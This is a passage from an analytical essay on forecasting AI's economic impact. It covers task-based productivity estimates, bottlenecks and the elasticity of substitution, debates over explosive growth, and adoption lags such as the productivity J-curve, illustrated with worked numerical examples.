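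That would leave output per hour about 20 per cent higher after a decade. The calculation in effect assumed that Claude would succeed at every task. In January 2026 Anthropic allowed for tasks that Claude fails to complete, which lowered the estimate to between about 1.0 and 1.2 percentage points a year, or 10 to 13 per cent over the decade.

Anthropic's estimate also relies on Claude's own estimates of the time it saved, and the conversations don't record how long people later spent checking and correcting the results. People tend to bring Claude the tasks it does well, so the savings may be smaller for similar work that they keep doing themselves. The estimate could also be too low, because it assumes that models stay at their 2025 level. Anthropic's percentages are for output per hour, which can also rise when firms invest in more equipment, so they are not directly comparable with gains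 in total factor productivity.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, applied Acemoglu's framework to newer evidence on exposure and cost savings in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025). It counted a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. The group expects AI to raise productivity by about 1.5 per cent by 2035 and 3.7 per cent by 2075. The 2035 figure is twice Acemoglu's for roughly the same period, but a small fraction of Merali's.

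### The next-best alternative

A sum of savings also depends on what people would do without the technology. The economic historian Robert Fogel made this point in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964) about American railways, which many historians had considered indispensable to the country's growth. Fogel estimated what it would have cost to carry the freight of 1890 by river, canal and wagon, including the costs of slower deliveries and winter ice on the waterways. He subtracted the cost of carrying it by rail and called the difference the social saving. It came to less than 5 per cent of that year's gross national product, a measure close to GDP.

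The savings from an AI application should be measured against the best existing alternative. Suppose reviewing a set of documents costs $100 by hand, $40 with older search software and $25 with a language model. The language model saves $75 compared with manual review, but a firm that already has the older software saves only $15, because it was already saving the other $60.

However, applying this correction to each application separately can make the total too low. Suppose there is no older software, and two AI systems can review the documents, one for $30 and the other for $25. Firms would pay $5 more without the cheaper system and lose nothing without the more expensive one, so the separate savings add up to $5. Together, the two systems save $75. Similarly, Fogel's figure for railways doesn't measure the value of cheap transport as a whole, because the canals he used as the alternative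 were also valuable. To value AI as a whole, a forecaster has to compare a world with all the applications to one with none of them, and allow for whatever people would have developed instead.

### Holding the economy's structure fixed

Fogel compared the cost of moving the same freight between the same places with and without railways. But without railways, people would have built farms and factories elsewhere and shipped different goods, and so could have avoided some of the extra transport costs. The direct saving from railways was therefore probably smaller than Fogel calculated. Their full effect could be larger, though, because his method leaves out any encouragement they gave to larger factories and new industries.

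Forecasters who add up tasks face a similar difficulty when the gains are large. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust*, a sceptical commentary from October 2026, argues that even if AI doubled productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, total output would rise by only 20 per cent, because those sectors make up about 20 per cent of the American and British economies. That estimate depends on what happens to the labour and capital that AI frees.

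Doubling productivity halves the cost of each unit. If people want the improved sectors' output to grow only in line with everything else, most of the freed resources move to other work and total output rises by about 11 per cent. If people keep spending the same share of their income on the improved sectors, total output rises by about 15 per cent. It rises by the full 20 per cent only if all the freed resources stay in those sectors and people value the extra output as highly as the original output. The table applies the same three assumptions to Merali's figures, in which AI raises productivity by 175 per cent in work that makes up 11.3 per cent of costs.

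| What happens to demand | Korea Times example | Merali's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Improved and other output grow in fixed proportion | 11% | 8% |
| Spending shares stay the same | 15% | 12% |
| All freed resources stay in the improved work | 20% | 20% |

Merali multiplies by the productivity gain, 175 per cent, but Hulten's formula uses the cost saving, which would be 64 per cent. The difference hardly matters for small gains, but here it produces the most favourable row of the table. A total of 8 to 12 per cent seems easier to defend, even if one accepts all of Merali's other assumptions. It would still be more than ten times Acemoglu's estimate. Tasks that AI does not improve could act as bottlenecks and limit the total.

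Firms could also reorganize work, which might raise the gains. In Merali's experiment, the strongest models working alone on analytical tasks received average grades above 6 out of 7. People using AI averaged about 4.35, however good their model was, and people without AI averaged 3.52. The participants seem to have made the best models' work worse. A firm that let those models do such tasks with less human editing could gain more than the experiment found, if it could still catch serious mistakes.

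### New products and faster research

Defenders of larger forecasts object that sums over existing tasks leave out the most important effects. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but excludes the channels that matter most. For example, a calculation based on cost savings can include the benefit of making an existing drug cheaper to manufacture, but not the benefit of a drug that cures a previously untreatable disease, because curing that disease was not an existing task.

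Faster research could outweigh all the savings Acemoglu adds up. Suppose AI helped scientists and engineers enough to raise total factor productivity growth from 1.0 to 1.2 per cent a year. After ten years, output from the same inputs would be about 2 per cent higher than otherwise, almost three times Acemoglu's estimate of 0.7 per cent. After thirty years, it would be about 6 per cent higher. Merali's calculation also omits this effect, and he says his total may therefore be a lower bound.

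The objection shows that the task sums are incomplete, but not by how much. Acemoglu also points out that some of the new tasks AI creates may be harmful, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online, so a forecaster can't assume that everything left out would add to human welfare. A rise in growth from 1.0 to 1.2 per cent is still far from the 3 per cent that would count as transformative. To close that gap through research alone, AI would have to triple the rate at which new ideas raise productivity. Evidence that it could do so would have to come from research itself, because forecasters can infer little about how fast scientists can make discoveries from savings in customer service or contract review.

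## How bottlenecks limit the total

Hulten's theorem lets a forecaster add up small cost savings without considering how the tasks depend on one another. When the savings are large, these dependencies matter because most products need several kinds of work, and speeding up one kind still leaves the others to do.

### Work in fixed proportions

Suppose each patient at a clinic needs an hour of staff time for reading scans and an hour for treatment. If AI makes the reading ten times as fast, each patient takes 66 minutes of staff time instead of 120. The same staff can then see 1.82 times as many patients, provided the people who used to read scans can help with treatment. Even if reading took no time, each patient would still need an hour of treatment, so the clinic could see only twice as many patients as before.

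The gains from separate improvements can't simply be added together either. Making treatment alone ten times as fast would also raise output by 82 per cent. The two gains sum to 164 per cent, but making both improvements cuts the time per patient to 12 minutes, which raises output by 900 per cent. Sceptics of rapid growth emphasise that applications covering only part of the work achieve much less than their speed suggests, while believers emphasise that applications covering all of it achieve more than the sum of their separate gains.

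### How easily people can switch

Few things have to be used in strictly fixed proportions. A clinic with nearly free scans might order more of them and catch some illnesses earlier, when they need less treatment. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, which is how strongly people shift towards something when it becomes cheaper relative to the alternatives. If the elasticity is 0.5, a 10 per cent fall in the relative price of scans leads people to use roughly 5 per cent more scans for each hour of treatment. An elasticity of zero means fixed proportions. At one, the share of their money that people spend on each thing stays the same when prices change, and above one they spend a growing share on whatever gets cheaper.

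The constant-elasticity formula gives the effect on total output. Let s be the share of all work that AI improves, a the number of times faster it becomes, and σ the elasticity. If labour is free to move to wherever it is most useful:

Output multiple = [(1 − s) + s × a^(σ − 1)]^(1/(σ − 1))

If AI makes half the work ten times faster and the elasticity is 0.5, the multiple is (0.5 + 0.5 × 10^(−0.5))^(−2), or 2.31. With infinite speed, the second term becomes zero and the multiple is 0.5^(−2), or 4. The table shows how much the multiple depends on the elasticity. When the elasticity is exactly one, the formula is undefined, and the multiple is a^s instead.

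| Elasticity | Half the work ten times faster | Half the work infinitely fast | Improved half's share of spending after the tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.82 | 2 | 9% |
| 0.3 | 2.08 | 2.69 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 2.31 | 4 | 24% |
| 0.75 | 2.69 | 16 | 36% |
| 1 | 3.16 | no limit | 50% |

The elasticity of substitution makes a moderate difference to the total when an improvement is tenfold and a very large difference when it is unlimited. If the elasticity is one or higher, there is no bottleneck.

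### O-rings and cost disease

The economist Michael Kremer described a similar dependence in 1993, for quality rather than speed. He named his model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In the model, a product requires several tasks, and a mistake in any of them can ruin it, so its expected value depends on the quality of all the tasks multiplied together. If workers do each of ten tasks with 90 per cent reliability, the product keeps 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35 per cent, of its potential value. If AI does five of the tasks perfectly, that rises to 59 per cent, and it cannot rise further until someone improves the other five.

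Improving a task also helps more when the others are done well. Perfecting one of the ten adds about 4 percentage points if the other nine stay at 90 per cent, but 10 points if they are already perfect. An application that looks barely worthwhile today could become valuable once others have succeeded.

In the 1960s, William Baumol described an effect on prices now known as Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time to perform as it did two centuries ago, but the musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere or they would find other work. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to machine-made goods. *The Gradient*'s article *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* applies this idea to AI with an example economy that produces only opinion pieces and buildings. A hundredfold increase in writing speed may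 only double the size of that economy.

The last column of the earlier table shows the same effect in spending. With an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold productivity gain in the improved half of the economy cuts its share of spending from 50 to 24 per cent. Further progress there then adds less to overall growth, so growth can slow even while AI keeps improving at the same rate. For example, if productivity grows by 10 per cent a year in the improved half and 1 per cent in the rest, overall growth starts at 5.5 per cent a year. It falls to about 3.2 per cent by the time productivity in the improved half has risen tenfold relative to the rest.

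### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) quantify these ideas in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They call tasks "weak links" because the scarcest task limits total output when the elasticity is below one. Their main calculations use an elasticity of 0.3.

They first ask what would happen if AI did a fixed set of tasks with infinite productivity and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by:

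(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP. Unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2 per cent with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and by less than 1 per cent with 0.3. In the paper's second scenario, AI does half of all paid labour for free, roughly the part that people could do remotely on a computer. This labour accounts for a third of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.3, the formula gives a gain of about 19 per cent, although the paper prints 18. That is slightly below the 22 per cent that would follow from ten years of tripled productivity growth. The gain would be 50 per cent with an elasticity of 0.5, and 238 per cent with 0.75.

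Jones and Tonetti also studied the past by having ChatGPT list tasks that have long been essential in various American industries and estimate when machines took over each one. By these estimates, people did 67 per cent of the tasks in private business in 1950 but 19 per cent in 2023. Yet labour still received 58 per cent of the income that year, as one would expect from cost disease. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If businesses had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, at least 87 per cent of the later growth in total factor productivity would not have happened, however much the existing machines improved.

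The direction of that result is believable, but its size depends on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum advantage of machines falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

They also simulate the future, using a model in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. If machines keep improving as they have in private business, growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth reaches 6.1 per cent in 2030 and 9.6 per cent in 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This faster simulation starts at 4.2 per cent growth in 2020, about twice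 the actual trend, so its early dates are hard to take literally. They also warn that the draft's numbers may change. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cites 13 per cent for 2040 from another version.

### Where the freed workers go

When AI takes over a third of the work, the people and equipment that used to do it become available for the rest. The clinic example included this effect, but Jones and Tonetti's formula for a fixed set of tasks assumes that the freed people and equipment add nothing there. If they could all move, and were as useful in the remaining tasks as the people and equipment already there, the gain from automating a third of the economy would be 78 per cent instead of 19. The table uses an elasticity of 0.3 in both columns.

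| Share of work AI does with infinite productivity | Output multiple if freed resources add nothing elsewhere | Output multiple if they all move |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.16 |
| One third | 1.19 | 1.78 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2.69 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 72 |

Over the next decade or so, workers will probably be able to move between tasks, but only slowly and incompletely. A translator can retrain as a nurse, but not in a month, and some never will. Jones and Tonetti's longer simulations let labour move between tasks, so their slow growth comes instead from how gradually machines take over the tasks that people still do.

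How much damage a bottleneck does also depends on its kind. Former scan readers can help if treatment is slow because the clinic has too few nurses, but extra staff will not shorten the years researchers must wait to see whether a drug works. In Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Luis Garicano says that AI can propose any number of cancer drugs, but clinical trials and regulatory approval, which take years, will not suddenly speed up to match. He still thinks AI is probably as big a revolution as the industrial one.

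### What double-digit growth would take

The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, respond to predictions from the AI industry of growth between 10 and 100 per cent a year. They accept that AI's capabilities are exploding and that standard theory allows growth to explode too. But they list five assumptions that all have to hold for double-digit growth:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
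- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates, and not on goods that still need human work or scarce physical inputs.
- Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
- Technology improves explosively because AI automates research and development.

Moll and Imas doubt that all five will hold, so they consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years, and 4 to 5 per cent a much more reasonable baseline. They stress that they are not making a forecast and that the uncertainty is enormous. They have also bet that growth in American GDP per person will stay below 15 per cent in every year through 2033. The bet is a safer position than the one in their essay, because a year of 12 per cent growth would contradict the essay without losing them the bet.

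Moll and Imas recommend thinking about how rich a country will be before thinking about its growth rate. Doubling income in fifteen years takes growth of 4.7 per cent a year. Growth of 16.6 per cent a year would make people ten times as rich in fifteen years and a hundred times as rich in thirty. Someone who doubts that people will become that rich has the same reason to doubt the growth rate, even if 16.6 per cent sounds modest.

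Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5 per cent annual growth could meet the lower threshold for transformative AI, a tripling of productivity growth, if most of the extra growth came from higher productivity and not simply from more machines. American growth is now about 2 per cent a year, so the baseline would add two to three percentage points, while tripling productivity growth would add two. Their argument is therefore much stronger against an economic explosion than against societal transformation in this weaker sense.

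Some of the five assumptions are also less necessary than others. Only very destructive cyber incidents would cancel several percentage points of growth. It is also disputed whether automated research is needed, since one of the strongest replies to the bottleneck argument assumes no new technology.

### Checking what AI produces

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that as AI takes over execution, people's capacity to check the results becomes the limit on growth. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep reducing the cost of automating a task, but the cost of verifying the results falls more slowly because verification depends on human time and experience.

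Suppose an engineer takes eight hours to write a safety report and a colleague then takes one hour to check it. If AI writes the report instantly and checking still takes an hour, the total time per report falls from nine hours to one. But if checking takes three hours because nobody on the team knows how the AI reached its conclusions, the total falls only to three hours, and a faster AI would not reduce it further.

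Catalini and colleagues point out that people can check the output of chatbots, image generators and tools that write short pieces of code in seconds, which may explain why these applications spread first. They also argue that the supply of people who can check AI's work could shrink, because people become experts by doing the junior work that AI now takes over. They warn that using one AI system to check another could create false confidence, because the two may share blind spots. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that competing language models often choose the same wrong answers, which gives that warning some support.

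Firms could also skip the checks, and Catalini and colleagues expect many to do so because the firm keeps the savings while others bear part of the risk. Measured output would then rise faster than reliable output, so a recorded jump in growth might overstate the benefit. Their model is theoretical, though, and they do not measure how long checking takes. Automated tests and mathematical proofs already make some outputs easy to verify, and Catalini and colleagues recommend investing heavily in such tools.

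Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks, because programmers took up AI early and leave detailed records of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) find that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise correspondingly. Under fixed proportions, these figures would result if writing code had taken about 36 per cent of the work behind a release and became 2.8 times as fast, while the rest, such as design, testing and review, took as long as before.

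That calculation is only an illustration. Programmers with AI may make many small changes that add little, so more activity may not mean faster work, and a release may now contain more than it used to. Either possibility is a reason not to treat the 180 per cent as a gain in output. The weak response of downloads points to another limit, which is the time and attention users have for new programs. Even finished software may therefore produce less value than forecast in a list of applications.

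### Who buys the output

Automation could also weaken the demand that makes it profitable. In *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues that automation on a transformative scale would raise investment's share of output. The consumer market would shrink relative to the economy, which could leave too little return on AI innovation. If consumption fell from 80 to 60 per cent of output, for example, the consumer market would be a quarter smaller for an economy of the same size.

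Automation can also reduce demand by putting people out of work. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas finds that this could push growth towards the lower end of current forecasts, but that the economy would shrink only under assumptions that are probably too extreme. He suggests remedies such as a sovereign wealth fund that gives people a stake in the income from capital. Weak demand is therefore easier to overcome than the length of a clinical trial, because a government can change who receives the income from machines.

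Weak consumer demand also limits growth less if firms and governments buy the output. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, treats the shift from consumption to investment as the main reason an automated economy would grow quickly. He argues that people now consume about four fifths of what they produce because extra factories would have no workers to staff them. If robots could staff them, reinvesting far more would be worthwhile. Rungcharoenkitkul agrees with Binder that investment would take a larger share of output, but they disagree about whether that investment would still be worthwhile when consumers buy a smaller share.

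### Can investment remove the bottlenecks?

A bottleneck is also an opportunity for profit. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, making half the economy ten times as productive raises output 2.31-fold and leaves the other half with 76 per cent of all spending. Making that other half ten times as productive too raises output to 10 times its original level, a further gain of 4.3-fold. The second improvement multiplies output by almost twice as much as the first, so investors and inventors have a strong reason to attempt it.

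Some writers argue that AI could eventually remove every important bottleneck in this way. In Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Tom Davidson finds a plausible economic case for it. Today a country can double its factories but not its workforce, so each additional factory adds less than the last. If AI systems and robots could do all the work people do, the country could build workers too. Doubling both would at least double output, which could pay for still more factories and workers. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* reports that Davidson expects annual growth to rise from 3 to 30 per cent as robots take over, much as it rose from 0.3 to 3 per cent with the Industrial Revolution. In Open Philanthropy's summary of his report, however, he commits only to a probability of "at least 10%" for such explosive growth this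 century.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) review nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and conclude that none decisively rules out explosive growth. They answer Baumol by separating the size of a gain from its speed. If bottlenecks limit automation to a fourfold rise in output, growth would average about 3.5 per cent a year if the rise took forty years, but about 15 per cent if it took ten. Growth can therefore be very fast for a time even if some tasks are never automated.

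Epoch AI found the same thing in its economic model, GATE. *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that annual growth in the model may exceed 20 per cent when AI has automated only 30 per cent of useful tasks. The model includes bottlenecks, since its substitution parameter of −0.65 corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6, and stricter bottlenecks rarely prevent explosive growth. The constant-elasticity formula suggests how this can happen. If labour moves freely, automating 30 per cent of work with infinite productivity raises output about 2.5-fold, or 20 per cent a year over five years. Automating so much of the economy in five years would be extraordinarily quick, and Epoch AI itself finds the speed implausible.

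Critics reply that these results assume away the main difficulty. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, both Davidson's conclusion and Erdil and Besiroglu's depend on human labour no longer being a necessary input. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu debates a sceptic who warns that a growth model's simplifications may stop being harmless far outside the conditions it was designed for. Besiroglu answers that growth has accelerated before, with the spread of farming and again with industry. Those episodes show that acceleration is possible, though growth didn't approach 30 per cent a year in either.

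### Robots and physical work

Even an AI system that could do every job on a computer would still leave physical work to be done. In *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, Körding and Marinescu argue that intelligence and physical work depend on each other, so more of one brings diminishing returns without more of the other. They compare AI to a baseball player with an infinitely clever brain, who would still miss balls out of reach.

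Binder answers that AI able to do all remote work could also control robots. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, but they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every movement. He estimates that a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. The estimate leaves out electricity, repairs and the computing needed to run the robot, but even if those multiplied the cost several times, the robot would pay for itself within a year.

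To estimate how fast such an economy could grow, Binder used American government tables from 2017 that record what 402 industries buy from one another. If robots did all the work and the economy reinvested as much as possible, physical output would double about every year. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time somewhat, but it would stay well under two years. If the economy reinvested only half its output, doubling would take 20 months. The calculation leaves out new technology and faster research. The first doubling would take several years, because few robots exist now and the machine tools to make more are scarce.

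Binder also argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to that one, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more people. This matches the fixed-proportions formula when labour can move freely. It is a good reply to the bottleneck argument when most workers could learn the remaining task, such as basic maintenance, but a weaker one when the task takes ten years of training or depends on a permit.

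Binder's result concerns physical output, which can grow much faster than GDP. Suppose physical goods and human services each start with half of all spending, the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, and physical output doubles every year for ten years, to about a thousand times its original level. If the quantity of services doesn't change, total output only doubles, which is about 7 per cent growth a year. If former factory and office workers move into services and double their quantity, total output quadruples, which is about 15 per cent a year. Binder could therefore be right about physical output and Moll and Imas could still win their bet.

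Some services may always require people because customers want a person. Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* shows that even a mild preference for live human musicians, for example, could keep labour's share of income high, since machines can multiply without limit while the number of people stays roughly the same. Trammell still thinks such preferences probably won't keep the share high in the long run, partly because many other goods will also stay scarce. And a thousandfold increase in factories, weapons and housing would transform society even if expensive services like concerts held GDP growth to an ordinary pace.

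### The assumption that decides the dispute

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports that forecasts of AI's annual contribution to growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 per cent. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the divide largely to economists' belief that weak links seriously constrain growth. But both sides have produced explosive growth in models with an elasticity below one. Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 in both their slow and fast simulations, and only the fast one leads to infinite income by 2060.

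What differs between their simulations is how quickly machines take over the remaining human tasks. In the slow one, the share of tasks that people do starts out shrinking by 1.7 per cent a year, so it would take about 41 years to halve at that pace. In the fast one it shrinks by 4 per cent a year, which would halve it in about 17. To go from 19 per cent of tasks to 1 per cent within ten years, the share would have to shrink by about a quarter every year. Jones and Tonetti give a rough measure of whether growth feeds on itself:

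Feedback ≈ (0.5% + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / 3%

Here 0.5 per cent is the yearly improvement in people's own productivity, and 3 per cent is the economy's initial growth rate, including population growth. If the result is above one, growth eventually explodes. The result is almost exactly one in the slow simulation and about two in the fast simulation. Raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.5 would increase the slow simulation's result to about 1.3, so the elasticity still matters, but explosive growth within a couple of decades also requires rapid automation.

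The decisive assumption is therefore that AI and robots will take over nearly all essential work, including physical work and checking, by the forecast date. Jones (2026) says in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links. Bayesian Investor, who expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, disagrees with Jones mainly because he expects automation sooner. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away*, even Erdil and Besiroglu, who expect the economy to double every year after automation this extensive, don't expect it until 2045 or later. Their forecast is compatible with Moll and Imas's view of the next fifteen years.

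A list of applications provides little evidence for that assumption. Under fixed proportions, forty successful applications that together cover half of all work could at most double output, and more applications within that half would not raise the limit. To support a forecast of explosive growth, a forecaster has to identify the essential work that no application on the list would do, and show what would take it over and when.

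## How long adoption takes

The adoption lag is the time between when an application first works and when it is widely used. Any forecast with a deadline has to allow for this lag, because an application that first works in 2034 may still have little effect on the economy in 2036, however useful it eventually becomes.

### Methods, applications and adoption

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast of slow change on the different speeds at which AI methods, applications and adoption advance. They use "methods" to mean techniques such as large language models, which determine what AI systems can do.

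Methods can improve quickly. AlphaZero, a program that learns games by playing against itself, became better at chess than any human within hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle, in which better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data for the next version. This process took more than two decades because safety limited how much each new version could drive.

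Adoption can lag even further behind. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most of these systems still use simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none uses the design behind today's language models.

Adoption takes time partly because testers often miss serious errors. The medical software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which isn't yet known when a warning would be useful.

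Even where mistakes are less dangerous, people need time to change their habits and learn what can go wrong. Much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so each one may have to adapt AI to its own work. Developers then improve their products in response to what users learn. This cycle took several decades with electricity, computers and the internet, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to be slow for AI no matter how fast methods improve.

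Their evidence is strongest for applications where a mistake can injure someone or deprive them of their freedom. They acknowledge that language models have made translation products relatively easy to build, and a forecaster has little reason to expect adoption of such a product to take as long as it does for a system that reads medical scans. They present slow change as the median outcome but don't assign probabilities to it.

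### Electricity and other precedents

The best-known historical case is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David (1990) described in *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Thomas Edison opened his first central generating stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half only in the early 1920s, when electrification also began to raise manufacturing productivity noticeably, about forty years after Edison's stations opened.

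At first, factory owners replaced a central steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. This saved them little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of production instead of around the power source. This rearrangement required new buildings, different training and more independence for workers. Owners had little reason to pay for these changes until their old factories wore out.

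Homes took about as long to adopt electricity. In the speech *Innovation At The Speed Of AI*, US Federal Reserve governor Waller (2025) notes that electricity was a curiosity for a few wealthy city dwellers in the 1880s. Half of American homes had it by 1920 and 85 per cent by 1945.

Electricity might be an unusually slow example, since it needed wires to every building. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, 2010) covers a broader sample of 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag varied greatly between countries and technologies and was shorter for newer technologies.

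That average measures how long a technology took to reach a country, not how long it then took to spread there. It therefore matters more for a global forecast than for one about the United States, where many AI applications will appear first. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found, in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they get new technologies but falling further behind in how intensively they use them. So getting a technology sooner doesn't guarantee that a country will benefit from it sooner.

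### The productivity J-curve

Productivity statistics can make the early years of a new technology look worse than they are. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). To benefit from a general-purpose technology, firms also have to invest in training, new processes and new business models. These investments are valuable, but national accounts mostly don't count them as output because nobody sells them.

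Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $10 million of goods a year. The firm adopts AI and assigns ten of them to spend a year redesigning its work. Recorded output falls to $9 million, so measured productivity falls by 10 per cent. If the new design is worth $1 million, the firm is still producing as much as before. The next year all 100 employees return to making goods and produce $12 million. Measured productivity rises by a third, although it is only 20 per cent above its original level.

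Statisticians who don't count the redesign as an investment then overstate productivity, because they treat the whole increase as technical progress when part of it is a return on the earlier spending. On a graph, measured productivity falls below its true path and later rises above it, forming a J shape.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson adjusted American total factor productivity for uncounted investments connected with research, software and computer hardware. Their measure was 15.9 per cent higher than the official one at the end of 2017. Software accounted for much of the difference, which suggests that uncounted investment can hide a lot of progress for a long time.

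With the J-curve, defenders of the additive argument have a good answer to anyone who infers from weak productivity figures that AI has failed. But *Uspeh umetne inteligence še ni uspeh gospodarstva*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, points out that the curve doesn't show that a surge is coming. An unsuccessful technology would also produce weak figures. Firms reorganising their work on a large scale would be better evidence, since the theory attributes the later gains to that investment. Realtid's *AI ökar tempot*, a Swedish report on research at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, mentions few signs of this so far. The bank's researchers nevertheless think the economy could be in the early stages of a boom that will be clear only in hindsight.

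### What a deadline does to forty applications

In the earlier example, forty applications, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, gave four expected successes, and success included wide use by the forecast date. Suppose instead that the forecaster has estimated only the chance that each application will first work within ten years. This mistake is easy to make, because demonstrations and test results show whether a system works but not how soon people will use it.

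Suppose that the dates when the four expected successes first work are spread evenly over the ten years, and that each then takes eight more years to reach half of its eventual use. Only those that work within the first two years will reach half use in time:

4 × (10 − 8)/10 = 0.8

If the lag is three years, any application that works within the first seven years will reach half use, so the expected number is 2.8. The table also gives the chances of reaching two targets, assuming the applications are independent.

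| Lag to half of eventual use | Expected number at half use after ten years | Chance of at least 1 | Chance of at least 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 98.5% | 37% |
| 3 years | 2.8 | 95% | 15% |
| 5 years | 2 | 87% | 5% |
| 8 years | 0.8 | 55% | 0.1% |

With an eight-year lag, it is only slightly more likely than not that even one application will be widely used. Yet all four expected successes would reach half use within eighteen years. Two forecasters could therefore agree about which applications will work and when, but disagree about whether AI will have transformed anything by a particular date.

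Counting only applications that have reached half their eventual use is somewhat strict, because an application at a quarter of its eventual use already has some effect. But this threshold is lenient if the claimed effect depends on nearly everyone using the application.

Lags can also have common causes. A hospital with outdated records software will be slow to adopt a scan reader, an appointment scheduler and a note-taking system, and uncertainty about who is liable for mistakes could delay all three in every hospital. Suppose there is an even chance that the lag is three years for all forty applications and an even chance that it is eight years for all of them. The expected number at half use is 1.8. It would be the same if each application had its own independent lag of three or eight years, but the chances would differ:

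| | Independent lags | Shared lag |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 at half use | 84% | 75% |
| At least 5 at half use | 3% | 7% |

Like other common causes, the shared lag makes both extremes more likely. Adoption can also get easier as it proceeds. Once the hospital has replaced its records software for the first application, the second and third may take much less time to adopt.

### Access, intensity and productivity in 2026

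Reports on how quickly AI is spreading often mix three measures: how many people or firms have access to it, how intensively they use it, and how much more they produce as a result.

*AI And The Economy* (Jefferson, 2025), a speech by the Fed's vice chair, reports that the number of people using ChatGPT each week rose from 500 million at the end of March 2025 to more than 800 million in October. American firms have been slower to adopt AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports Census Bureau data showing that about 18 per cent of them used it at the end of 2025. The share had reached 22 per cent by August 2026, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

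If the share keeps rising by four points every eight months, half of American firms will use AI by about spring 2031, roughly eight and a half years after ChatGPT's release. This straight-line forecast is crude, and new technologies often spread faster midway through adoption than at the start. Still, it suggests that the example's eight-year lag is not unreasonably pessimistic, even for a technology that anyone with a browser can try.

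Other surveys give much higher figures. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, 69 per cent of businesses reported using AI, according to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. TechInformed, summarising Allen's note, reports that 41 per cent of American workers used generative AI for work in November 2025 and that 78 per cent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

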